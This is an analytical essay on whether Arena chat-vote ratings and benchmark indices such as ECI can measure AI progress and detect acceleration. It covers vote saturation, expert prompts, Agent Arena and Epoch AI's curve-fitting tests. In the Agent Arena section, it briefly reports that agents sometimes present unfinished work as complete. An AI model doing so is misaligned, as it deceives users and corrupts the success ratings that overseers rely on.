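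|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | 17 points |
| 10% | 55% | 35 points |
| 20% | 60% | 70 points |
| 30% | 65% | 108 points |
| 50% | 75% | 191 points |

The formula contains no term for how much better the winning answers are. If voters can see a difference on 10 percent of prompts, the better model leads by 35 points, whether its answers on those prompts are slightly better or much better.

Later generations face the same limit. Suppose the same 10 percent of prompts separate every pair of models, so that each model wins 55 percent of votes against every older one. If the rating gaps added up, the third generation would be 70 points above the first. But it also wins only 55 percent of votes against the first, so the fitted ratings have to be closer together. With equal numbers of battles, ten generations would span about 63 points and a thousand about 70. The top rating can keep climbing only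 if people keep bringing prompts on which the newest model visibly beats all the earlier ones.

On a real leaderboard, s is a net figure. A model that clearly wins on 40 percent of prompts and clearly loses on 30 percent gets the same 35-point lead as one that clearly wins on 10 percent and is indistinguishable on the rest. A small gap therefore doesn't prove saturation, since the two models could also have different strengths.

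### Questions that are too easy

When both answers are correct and clear, voters can't tell which model is better. Suppose each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last and never fails where an older model succeeded, and voters notice every mistake. When the error rate falls from 20 to 10 percent, voters see a difference on 10 percent of prompts, and the new model leads the previous one by 35 rating points. The next halving produces a lead of 17 points, and the one after that produces a lead of 9.

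Such a scale can hide acceleration completely. If the first halving takes a year and the second takes six months, the pace of improvement has doubled, but the frontier rises by 2.9 points a month in both periods.

Ties give some idea of how often voters can't separate two answers. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, counted 1.37 million Arena comparisons up to September 2024, of which 20.4 percent were ties. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the median tie rate was 11.4 percent across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, but 21.1 percent among pairs whose decisive votes split almost evenly. Ties are thus most common between closely matched models, such as those at the top of the leaderboard.

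Ties are also common between versions of the same model. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), they made up 44 percent of votes between two versions, compared with 35 percent for unrelated models. But when voters did choose between two versions, they agreed with one another more than the ratings predicted, as if the rating gap were 37 percent larger. This is roughly what we would expect from the simple model, with no visible difference on many prompts and a clear one on a few. It also means that ratings slightly understate how far a company's new version beats its old one. With ties counted as half a win, as Arena counts them, the gap in direct votes is 19 percent larger than the rating gap, so a 24-point gap would look like 29 points.

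A prompt can also fail to separate two models because it is too hard for both. Of the votes that Chen and colleagues examined, 18.7 percent were ordinary ties and nearly as many were "both are bad". A later model that can answer a prompt both models failed will win the vote, so in 2024 better models still had plenty of room to gain votes. The split of decisive votes also stayed steady in that study, which suggests that voters weren't losing their ability to judge.

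The difficulty of the prompts is harder to judge. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) set out seven criteria, including specificity, domain knowledge and the need for technical accuracy, and used a Meta model to check more than a million prompts against them. By LMArena's count, 37 percent of prompts were hard in mid-2025. The classifier it used then missed about 40 percent of the hard prompts in a test set and wrongly included some easy ones, so the true share may be closer to half. But a prompt can meet the criteria even if models answer it well. For example, a request for a specific piece of working code could count as hard in 2024 and be routine for a model of late 2026.

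Many people evidently ask questions that a very cheap model answers well enough. On Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 1,436 points, 91 fewer than the leader, at about a hundredth of the price. It would still win 37 percent of direct votes against the leader. In the simple model, this means voters see a net difference between the two on only about a quarter of prompts.

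### Answers that voters cannot check

Voters sometimes can't tell that one answer is better than another. One of Arena's examples of a checkable claim is that the "disable" statement in Verilog, a chip-design language, cannot disable a function. Few people could judge that at a glance, and someone who had to ask may struggle to judge the answer.

In July 2026, Arena published an audit of the facts in its models' answers. It drew about 130,000 text battles at random and extracted 1.3 million claims that could be checked on the web. AI search agents estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena calibrated those estimates against claims with known answers. Answers contained five such claims on average, and 87 percent were true. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would have a 50 percent chance of containing at least one false one. Real errors probably cluster,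 which would make the share of flawed answers lower.

Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' accuracy and their success in votes. Nearly every company's models had become more popular over time, but only OpenAI's had become steadily more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025. A company can therefore make its models more accurate without gaining many points.

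The audit is limited evidence about voters because it compares averages for whole models and doesn't show how often a particular person preferred a false answer to a true one. It also relied on AI agents to do the checking, and a model could avoid false claims by making no claims at all. Wu and Aji's experiment with planted errors is more direct evidence.

When voters miss errors, s shrinks in proportion. If voters caught only half the mistakes in the example of halving error rates, the three gains would fall from 35, 17 and 9 points to 17, 9 and 4. Voters may miss a larger share of mistakes as models improve, because the remaining ones are likely to be subtle.

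Arena now lets visitors combine votes and accuracy in a single rating that gives accuracy a 25 percent weight. This option is off by default, so the ratings that make headlines still come from votes alone.

### Differences of taste

Voters who check everything may still disagree. If half the voters prefer one model's short answers and half prefer another's thorough ones, each model wins 50 percent of the time, and those win rates stay the same if both models' answers become more accurate. Tie rates don't reveal this problem, because each voter may have a firm preference.

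The effect can be large. Suppose half the voters choose model A 70 percent of the time and the other half choose model B 70 percent of the time. The models are 147 points apart within each group, but their overall ratings are equal.

There is less evidence that this happens on Arena than there is on ties or accuracy. Scale Labs, part of Scale AI, linked 108,176 prompts from Showdown battles and 583,043 other prompts to the job titles of the people who wrote them, and found that different professions use models differently. This shows that they ask for different things, but only suggests that they also prefer different answers. Prolific's *HUMAINE* explains that the company, which recruits people for research studies, weights the scores on its own leaderboard to match a target population. Weighting makes the average more representative, but opposite preferences still cancel out.

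### The text leaderboard in 2026

The best rating on Arena's text leaderboard was 1,503 in March 2026, by Stanford HAI's figures, and 1,527 on 22 November. It rose 24 points in about eight months, or 3 points a month, down from 7.5 a month over the previous year. A 24-point lead corresponds to winning 53.4 percent of direct votes, or an s of about 7 percent.

Ratings from different dates may not be on the same scale, but one model allows these two to be compared. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of the leaderboard from the spring, lists the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.6 in first place with 1,502 points. In November, Arena listed Claude Opus 4.6 (High), apparently the same version under a new label, with 1,503. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over it was therefore also 24 points when both were rated in the same fit. Allowing for both error margins, the true gain was probably between 13 and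 35 points, and even 35 would be only about 4.4 a month. The slowdown looks real, unless the switch to style control inflated the earlier figure.

Claude Opus 4.6 (High) was still in seventh place in November, one point above Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released nine months after Opus 4.6. Arena's voters rated the two as practically equal in chat. Yet Fable 5.2 led Arena's ranking of coding agents the same day, and scores on many benchmarks had risen steeply since the spring.

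Saturation would explain this, but so would slow progress in chat. Arena's accuracy audit gives some support to the second explanation, since the accuracy of Google's and Anthropic's models had stayed about the same over the preceding year. If their chat answers weren't becoming more truthful, voters can't have been overlooking a large improvement in truthfulness, though they could still have overlooked deeper reasoning or better judgment on hard problems.

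Labs may also have shifted their effort from chat to agents and programming. In November, OpenAI's models held six of the top fifteen places on the coding-agent ranking and none of the top fifteen on the text leaderboard. Since July, the top score relative to Kimi K3's had risen nearly six times as many points in front-end development as in text. Both facts fit a shift in effort, but they also fit saturation, because there is more room for visible improvement in building a working program than in answering an everyday question. The two explanations may reinforce each other, since a lab has little reason to work on chat answers that voters already can't tell apart.

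Comparing the models on the hardest chat prompts would help show whether saturation or slow improvement explains the small overall gap. If Carbon led Opus 4.6 by 100 points on those prompts, saturation would account for most of the gap. If it led by about 24 points, as it does overall, chat quality probably did improve slowly. Without that comparison, eight flat months on the text leaderboard are weak evidence of a slowdown in AI, even for chat.

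### Keeping only the hardest prompts

Arena opened an Expert leaderboard on 5 November 2025. It counts only votes on prompts that are unusually specific and require unusually deep reasoning. These prompts make up 5.5 percent of the total, while the older Hard category covers about a third, according to Arena's changelog.

Expert prompts make up such a small share of the total that they can barely affect the overall rating. A model that won every expert prompt against a rival and split the rest evenly would win 52.75 percent of all votes and lead by 19 points.

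LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared general and Expert ratings for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025 with style control applied. Claude Opus 4.5 had 1,460 points on the general leaderboard and Grok 4.1 had 1,465, but on the Expert leaderboard Opus had 1,545 and Grok had 1,440. That 105-point gap means that Opus would win about 65 percent of direct votes on expert prompts. In the simple model, s would be 29 percent. The general ratings imply that Opus won about 49 percent of votes on all prompts, so it must have won about 48 percent on the non-expert ones. Because expert prompts were a small share of the total, a slight preference for Grok on the other prompts was enough to hide the strong expert preference for Opus in the general ratings.

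The gap is too large to be noise. With 5.5 percent of the votes, error margins are a little over four times as wide, so a 4-point margin becomes 17 points, and the combined margin on the difference is about 24 points.

This pair is extreme, however. LMArena calls the difference between a model's expert and general results its "expert advantage". Opus 4.5 had the highest of all 139 models, at +85, while Grok 4.1 had -25. The median was +15 among models that reason at length before answering and -9 among the rest. That 24-point difference is a better guide to the typical effect, and it is much smaller than 105.

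An expert advantage can also close a gap between two models. If a model leads its rival by 20 points overall but its expert advantage is 20 points smaller, the two are level on the Expert leaderboard. The Expert leaderboard therefore reorders models and widens some of the gaps between them. It best addresses the problem of questions that are too easy. People who ask expert questions may be better judges of the answers, but those answers are also harder to check.

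### Watching agents at work

On 4 June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on work that people give to AI agents, such as fixing a program or researching a market. It dispenses with votes between two answers. Arena assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. The first version combined five signals:

- whether the user marks the task as a success
- whether the user's praise outnumbers complaints
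- whether the agent fixes a mistake after the user corrects it
- how quickly it recovers from a failed command
- whether it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist

Users are assigned models at random, so the users and tasks are similar across models on average. For each signal, a model's "net improvement" is the average outcome of its sessions minus the equally weighted average across all models. The headline figure is the mean of these net improvements across the signals.

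The jobs are longer than a typical chat question, averaging about 16 tool calls across the 128,244 sessions Arena recorded in one week. A failed command is also a failure whether or not the user understands it. But approval and praise still depend on the user's judgment. Arena found that agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, and a user who doesn't notice may mark the task as a success.

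The gaps between the leaders widened in the following months. Arena (2026) reported that on 13 August Claude Opus 5 was first with a net improvement of 12.19 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol second with 10.86. In an autumn listing by Arena, Claude Opus 5.5 had 20.35 percent and GPT-6 Astra 15.15. The rise from 12 to 20 percent is not a measure of progress, because the baseline is an average that changes whenever Arena adds models. Adding a few more weak ones would raise every other model's figure.

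Arena also changed two of the signals in between because they had begun to fail for good models. The score for correcting mistakes gave no credit to a model that needed no correction. Arena explained on 30 September that the newest models needed fewer corrections and that the old score did not count this advantage. The score for recovering from failed commands similarly left out sessions in which no command had failed, until Arena replaced it on 12 October. Measures of behavior can saturate too, and fixing them breaks the series that a forecaster would want to follow.

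By 22 November, Arena had moved to an index with larger numbers, the *Coding Index* (2026). It put Claude Fable 5.2 first with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and 258 ahead of fifteenth place. On the text leaderboard, 34 points separated first from fifteenth. The index is based on signals from working sessions and the text ratings are based on votes, so a point on one may not equal a point on the other.

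We can compare the ages of the leading models without relying on the scale. All of the top fifteen entries on the coding index were models that joined Arena in September 2026 or later. On the text leaderboard, six of the top fifteen were older, including both versions of Opus 4.6 from February. Agent Arena therefore seems to separate recent generations of models better than chat votes do, at least for programming.

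Fable 5.2's lead may exaggerate how much more work it can do. Its median task cost $33.11 and took an hour, compared with $8.60 and 26 minutes for Opus 5.5, so part of its lead may come from using more computing power per task. In the ranking for task completion, Fable 5.2 came second with 1,338 points, behind Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1,346) and just ahead of Opus 5.5 (1,334). Most of its 107-point lead must then come from the other signals, which cover user praise, instruction handling and command reliability.

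## How well Arena ratings match other measures of ability

Takeoff depends on abilities such as programming and AI research, while Arena's voters mostly judge chat answers. One way to check whether Arena ratings reflect those abilities is to use a model's rating to predict its scores on tests of them. If the predictions are accurate, the ratings carry information about those abilities, even if voters weren't considering them.

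The best evidence in Arena's favor comes from *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, early 2025), which used Arena ratings to forecast how well AI agents would do a year later at cybersecurity, machine-learning research and fixing software.

### From a date to a rating to a score

They plotted the ratings of frontier models against their release dates, drew a straight line through them and extended it to estimate the best rating at a future date. Then they fitted a curve that converts a rating into a score on a particular benchmark:

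score = 1/(1 + e^-(aR + b))

Here R is the rating, and a and b are the values that best fit existing models. The curve is S-shaped, so scores rise slowly while a test is far too hard, quickly once models can do about half of it, and slowly again near full marks.

In an invented example, the curve gives 50 percent for a model rated 1,300, 73 percent for one rated 1,350 and 88 percent for one rated 1,400. If the top rating is 1,300 today and rises 10 points a month, the forecast is 73 percent in five months and 88 percent in ten.

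The line uses only frontier models. Because there are few of them, the curve uses every model with a known score. This assumes that old and new models with the same rating have the same benchmark score.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the conversion on 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted the scores of each group after the first by fitting the curve to all the earlier groups. They did this for six benchmarks, on subjects such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and repeated it with three other predictors in place of the rating.

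| Predictor | Typical error in the predicted score |
|---|---|
| Composite of the other benchmarks | 0.068 (6.8 percentage points) |
| Arena rating | 0.080 |
| Computing power used in training | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Arena votes on whatever visitors happened to ask predicted exam scores almost as well as other exams did. Predictions from Arena ratings had 45 percent less error than predictions from release dates, so the ratings reflected more than newer models' tendency to be better.

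When the researchers tested frontier models, predicting the rating from the date and then the score from the rating gave an error of 0.095, compared with 0.125 for predicting the score directly from the date. But when they started from computing power, adding the rating step raised the error from 0.119 to 0.197. These figures are noisy because few models were on the frontier and some test periods lasted only two months.

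The benchmark composite predicted better than ratings in every comparison, and the gap was wide when the chain of predictions began with computing power (an error of 0.105 against 0.197). Pimpale and colleagues still chose ratings for their forecasts, because nearly every frontier model has one, while benchmark results are less complete. They also argued that "Elo ratings do not saturate", whereas a composite stops rising once models get top marks on all its tests. The rating formula has no upper limit, but the votes used to calculate ratings can still saturate.

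### What happened by January 2026

The three benchmarks in the forecast use tasks that take longer than an exam question. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making code run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 means matching human experts.

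Agents' scores depend heavily on the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' own simple agent and 62 percent with the best public one. The researchers therefore forecast scores for simple agents and the best agents separately, except on RE-Bench, where they had no data on the best agents.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the actual benchmark results and the median predictions for them from 421 survey respondents.

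| Benchmark | Arena-based forecast, simple agent | Arena-based forecast, best agents | Median survey forecast | Best result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |

For the best agents, the Arena-based forecasts were about as accurate as the survey's. Both were somewhat too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on Cybench.

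The forecast for simple agents on SWE-bench Verified was far too low. *AI in 2025* gives 74 percent for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. If those runs used a similarly simple agent, the forecast was 20 points too low. The longer-range forecast was even further off. It had simple agents reaching 90 percent only in January 2028, but Claude Opus 5 had reached 97 percent by 1 September 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), using an agent that SWE-bench describes as a simple loop with only a command line.

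RE-Bench matters most for takeoff because it is the closest of the three to AI research. The best score at the end of 2024 was 0.61, so the forecast implied a gain of 0.12 in a year. The actual gain was 0.52, though the comparison is rough because the final score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems. The central forecast was that agents would match experts around December 2026, about a year later than they did. Its 95 percent interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which was so wide that the actual date was unlikely to fall outside it.

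Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this could happen. Most models in their data had improved through larger training runs, and they thought reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, might bring faster progress than they had forecast.

A forecast like this can fail in two ways. Ratings can rise faster than the trend line, in which case Arena is still a good proxy and only the extrapolation was wrong. Or newer models can score higher on benchmarks than older models with the same rating, in which case the link between votes and ability has changed. Comparing individual models helps distinguish the two.

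### The same models on Arena and ECI

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI calculated, using data as of 1 September 2026, that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

Arena and ECI agree on the order of models that are far apart in ability. On the text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, Arena ranked Llama 2-70B 378th (ECI 113.6), the original GPT-4 307th (126.2), the first GPT-4o 236th (128.8), Gemini 3 Pro 24th (153.1) and Claude Fable 5 6th (162.5). Almost any reasonable measure would put models this far apart in the same order.

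Among more recent models, the match is much worse.

| Model | Released | Place on Arena | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | June 2026 | 6th (1,504 points) | 162.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | February 2026 | 7th (1,503 points) | 155.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 24th | 153.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (High) | November 2025 | 47th | 150.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 96th | 137.6 |
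| GPT-5.2 (High) | December 2025 | 108th | 153.3 |
| GPT-5 (High) | August 2025 | 113th | 150.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 119th | 147.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | July 2025 | 136th | 139.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 173rd | 144.8 |

GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI classes as a non-reasoning model, ranks above three OpenAI reasoning models on Arena, though they easily beat it on benchmarks. One of them, GPT-5.2, is almost 16 ECI points ahead, or more than a year of frontier progress. The ratings from 96th to 119th place may be very close together, so voters may prefer GPT-4.5 only slightly. But if ratings tracked ECI, GPT-5.2 would be far above GPT-4.5.

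Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 are one rating point apart on Arena, which is effectively a tie. On ECI they are 7.5 points apart, about half a year of progress. The size of that gap depends on the version of the index. In another Epoch AI dataset, compiled to see how long each model stayed in the lead, the gap is only about 5.5 points.

The versions may not match, either. Arena lists many models at a particular reasoning setting, while Epoch AI often gives one score for several settings. Its score for Opus 4.6 covers every setting from no thinking to the maximum, and its score for GPT-5.2 includes a setting above the "High" that Arena lists. This could explain part of the 16-point gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2, but probably not all of it. The bottom of GPT-5.2's 90 percent interval is 12 points above the top of GPT-4.5's.

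This problem doesn't affect the two Qwen models because both lists have separate entries for them. Alibaba released them on the same day, one to answer directly and one to reason first. The reasoning model scores almost 6 points higher on ECI but ranks 37 places lower on Arena.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, is the clearest example of how the mismatch affects jumps. Its 40-point lead on Arena equals more than five months of progress at the pace implied by Stanford HAI's figures. On ECI, which is based on benchmarks, the release looked ordinary. The model scored only 2 points above the previous best, OpenAI's o1, which is about seven weeks of progress, and landed just below Epoch AI's trend line. The uncertainty on both scales is large enough that the true step could have been bigger.

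A model can also lead other rankings but place lower on Arena. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that GPT-5.5 led rankings for coding, visual puzzles and overall intelligence in April 2026. Four days after its release, it was seventh on Arena's text leaderboard.

### Why the link weakened

The most likely explanation is that reasoning training improved a kind of work that short chats seldom test. In this training, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and the reasoning that led to correct answers is reinforced. This makes models much better at long problems where one wrong step ruins the result. Simple chat requests, such as a birthday poem or a recipe, leave less room for improvement.

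Suppose reasoning training raises a model's success rate on hard multi-step problems from 30 to 80 percent and changes nothing else. If such problems make up 5 percent of Arena's prompts, and voters always notice which answer is right, the new version would rate only about 9 points above the old one. On a benchmark of only such problems, its score would rise from 30 to 80 percent. A curve fitted to older models to predict benchmark scores from Arena ratings would badly underestimate the new version's score.

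Coding tasks involve far more work than the tasks on Arena's text leaderboard. For Claude Fable 5.2, the median text task costs $0.24, while the median coding task costs about 140 times as much. Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, are tied on the text leaderboard at 1,502 points, but on Arena's ranking of coding agents, Fable 5.2 is first and Fable 5.1 is tenth.

If this explanation is right, reasoning models should do relatively better on harder prompts. LMArena compared general and expert prompts and found that they usually do. GPT-4.5 scored 17 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones. OpenAI's o3, o4 and GPT-5 models scored 14 to 35 points higher, a gain of 31 to 52 points relative to GPT-4.5. One of the Qwen3 thinking models gained 64 by the same measure. Voters could evidently see much of the improvement when a prompt brought it out.

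There were exceptions. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, did slightly worse on expert prompts, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained more without its thinking mode than with it. Training on hard problems may also improve the answers a model gives without reasoning first.

Reasoning can't explain the whole mismatch. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 are both reasoning models with almost the same ECI, yet they are 84 places apart on Arena. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 have the same ECI and are 66 places apart. At the same level of benchmark ability, people seem to enjoy talking to some companies' models more than others.

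How a company builds reasoning into its models also matters. Eight Anthropic models appear on the text leaderboard at two reasoning settings, and every one ranks higher at the higher setting, although the gain is only 7 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. All three Qwen3 models that come in separate "Thinking" and "Instruct" versions rank lower in the "Thinking" version. Voters therefore don't dislike reasoning in general, but it raises Arena ratings much less than it raises benchmark scores.

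### The case for Arena as a proxy

Arena measures some abilities that ECI does not, so Arena is not necessarily wrong when the two disagree. Its text leaderboard is meant to show which model is "best at everyday chat", and somebody who wants help with a difficult letter may be better off with GPT-4.5 than with o3. Benchmarks rarely cover that kind of help because there is no answer key for it. Arena users also bring their own questions, so the leaderboard covers things that no benchmark designer thought of.

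Benchmarks leave out much of technical work too. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench's problems are "clean", with quick feedback and little going on in parallel, while real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. An agent can beat experts on such problems without being able to automate their jobs. Companies also train for benchmarks, as they do for Arena, and some people's job is to raise their company's SWE-bench score.

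Benchmark forecasts are also not a reliable guide to AI's economic effects. Survey respondents were close on most benchmarks, but they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. A measure of everyday usefulness might have predicted revenue better, but the survey didn't test whether Arena ratings would have done so.

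A single benchmark index can also hide differences between skills. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles but little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single number can rank people and models correctly on both.

As with style, this defense is stronger under Christiano's definition of takeoff than under Davidson's. A model that millions of people find helpful every day could add to economic output even if it cannot do research. The benchmarks are flawed for forecasting when AI will speed up AI research, but they at least test related work.

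A new model usually has an Arena rating within days, so a forecaster could use that rating as a first estimate of the model's ability until benchmark results arrive. The estimate needs a wide margin of error, because OpenAI models ranked between 96th and 119th have ECI scores ranging from 137.6 to 153.3. Frontier models took more than a year to improve by that much.

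## Benchmark indices and how to test for acceleration

Even if a jump reflects a real gain in relevant skills, it is evidence of acceleration only if the trend stays steeper afterwards. To check this, a forecaster needs a long series of scores on one scale. The most thorough tests so far use benchmarks instead of votes.

### One scale for many tests

No single benchmark can supply such a series, because models soon reach full marks on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI built ECI on their method. They predict a model's score on a benchmark with this formula:

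score = 1/(1 + e^(-a(C - D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Scores rise quickly once models reach the benchmark's level if the tasks are all about equally hard, and gradually if they range from easy to very hard. Arena's formula for turning a rating gap into a share of votes has the same shape, so a benchmark works like an opponent with a fixed rating.

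Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then fitted an ability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, to reproduce those scores as closely as possible, so nobody has to decide in advance how hard each benchmark is. They left out models with three or fewer benchmark results so that the benchmarks would have more models in common.

These overlaps link old models to new ones. In an invented example, every test has a slope of 1. A model scores 50 percent when its ability equals a test's difficulty and 88 percent when its ability is 2 units higher. An old model scores 50 percent on an easy test. Its successor scores 88 percent on that test and 50 percent on a harder one. A third model takes only the harder test and scores 88 percent. Each model is 2 units better than the last, so the first and third are 4 units apart, although they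 have no test in common.

Progress in this example is perfectly steady, but it would look different on each test, as the predicted scores show.

| Test | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Harder | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Very hard | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |

A sudden rise on one benchmark is weak evidence of acceleration, because progress would look like a slowdown to someone who watched only the easy test and like a takeoff to someone who watched only the very hard one.

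ECI's zero point and units are as arbitrary as Arena's. Epoch AI's *Methodology* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain is in theory equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other things people care about may not rise in proportion. When the index came out, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. Linear growth in ECI can therefore accompany exponential growth in task length.

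### A detector with many false alarms

Ho and colleagues used simulations to test whether their scale could be used to detect an acceleration. They simulated histories in which models suddenly began to improve 2, 4 or 8 times as fast, while new benchmarks got harder at a steady rate. They estimated the models' abilities from the simulated scores alone, then fitted a line with one bend to the frontier. They counted an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it was large enough.

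With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. Larger accelerations were hardly any easier to detect. Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 percent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter of them did.

However, the method also reported an acceleration in 38 percent of histories that had none. This rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose the method catches 90 percent of real accelerations (an invented figure) and a forecaster initially puts the chance of one at 20 percent. A reported acceleration would raise that to 37 percent, so a false alarm would still be more likely. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating a reported acceleration as a reason to investigate.

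In the real data up to late 2025, they found a bend in April 2024, after which the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast as before. This was just below the threshold of 2 they had set for detecting acceleration.

### Four measures and eight curves

A line that may bend will always fit past data at least as well as a straight one, because it can also stay straight. A better test is whether it predicts new data more accurately. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test in April 2026 to four measures of ability:

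- ECI
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems

For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves. One was a straight line. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which could differ in height and slope. A third could break wherever that best fit the data. The other five steepened continuously, and the most extreme was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

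For ECI, Epoch AI first fitted all eight curves to the scores of models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions for the next six months were from the actual scores. It then added one data point at a time, repeating the test until the data ran out. To see whether the ranking of the curves depended on a few models, it also dropped data points and checked whether a different curve came first.

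The pair of lines did best across ECI, the time horizon and mathematics. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the others and then improved about two to three times as fast. But on each measure, several of the curves that steepen continuously also predicted well, so past data can't yet rule them out. The pair of lines implies that AI progress sped up once and has continued at a steady rate since, whereas the hyperbola implies that it keeps getting faster.

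On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit the data best, with no sign of acceleration. Models on this benchmark get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on those conditions. The acceleration may therefore have been confined to the kinds of work companies trained for. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

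### When companies release models more often

More frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose the best models inside AI companies improve by one point a month, and the companies release a model every six months in the first year and every month in the second. A chart that carries each record forward until the next release will be 3 points behind the true level on average in the first year, but only half a point behind in the second. The chart's average score therefore rises by 14.5 points from the first year to the second, although the models improved by only 12.

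Releases have become more frequent. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led ECI for about a year after March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. Between February and June 2026, four models set records in turn.

Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways. The first used only models that set a record. The second carried each record forward day by day, as in the example. The third joined the records with straight lines, which removes the false acceleration. The fourth used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. This also guards against luck, because as companies release more models, one is more likely to set a record through measurement error. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

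### From 8 and 15 points to 6 and 14

Epoch AI has published two main estimates of how much the pace changed. In the first, based on models up to December 2025, the ECI frontier rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The second, based on data from September 2026, gives about 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. The ratio between the two rates is 1.85 in the first estimate and about 2.3 in the second, mainly because the first compares time periods and the second compares types of model.

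The first estimate used one continuous line that could bend but not jump. The second used two separate lines, one of them for reasoning models. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. That step of almost 5 points equals nearly nine months of progress at the old pace. A continuous line has to spread the step over the surrounding months, which makes the later slope steeper and moves the bend earlier. This probably explains why the first estimate put the bend five months before the first reasoning models.

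The first estimate also included models from before 2023. Between December 2021 and GPT-4's release in March 2023, the best score rose by 17 or 22 points, depending on which of two Google models from that December is the starting point. That is 13 to 17 points a year, about as fast as after the bend. Some of the acceleration in 2024 may have been a return to this earlier pace after the slow year that followed GPT-4. But the early scores are very uncertain. The 90 percent interval for Gopher, one of the two starting models, runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the pre-2023 models does not substantially change its conclusions.

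The size of the change is uncertain too. In the first estimate, the 90 percent interval for the speedup ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the bend ran from March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI resampled the frontier models, the bent line scored better than the straight one in 90 percent of the samples by one standard criterion, and in about 80 percent by another that penalizes complexity more. AI progress probably accelerated, but these estimates are too uncertain to support the claim that it "doubled" in April 2024.

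### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than its earlier models at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the accompanying report, Anthropic introduced its own version of ECI. This version applies the same method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

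To look for acceleration, Anthropic divided the slope of its own frontier after a chosen model by the slope before it. It calculated this slope ratio three times, placing the break at each of the three previous models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes on the method, gives the slopes from Anthropic's chart.

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
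|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
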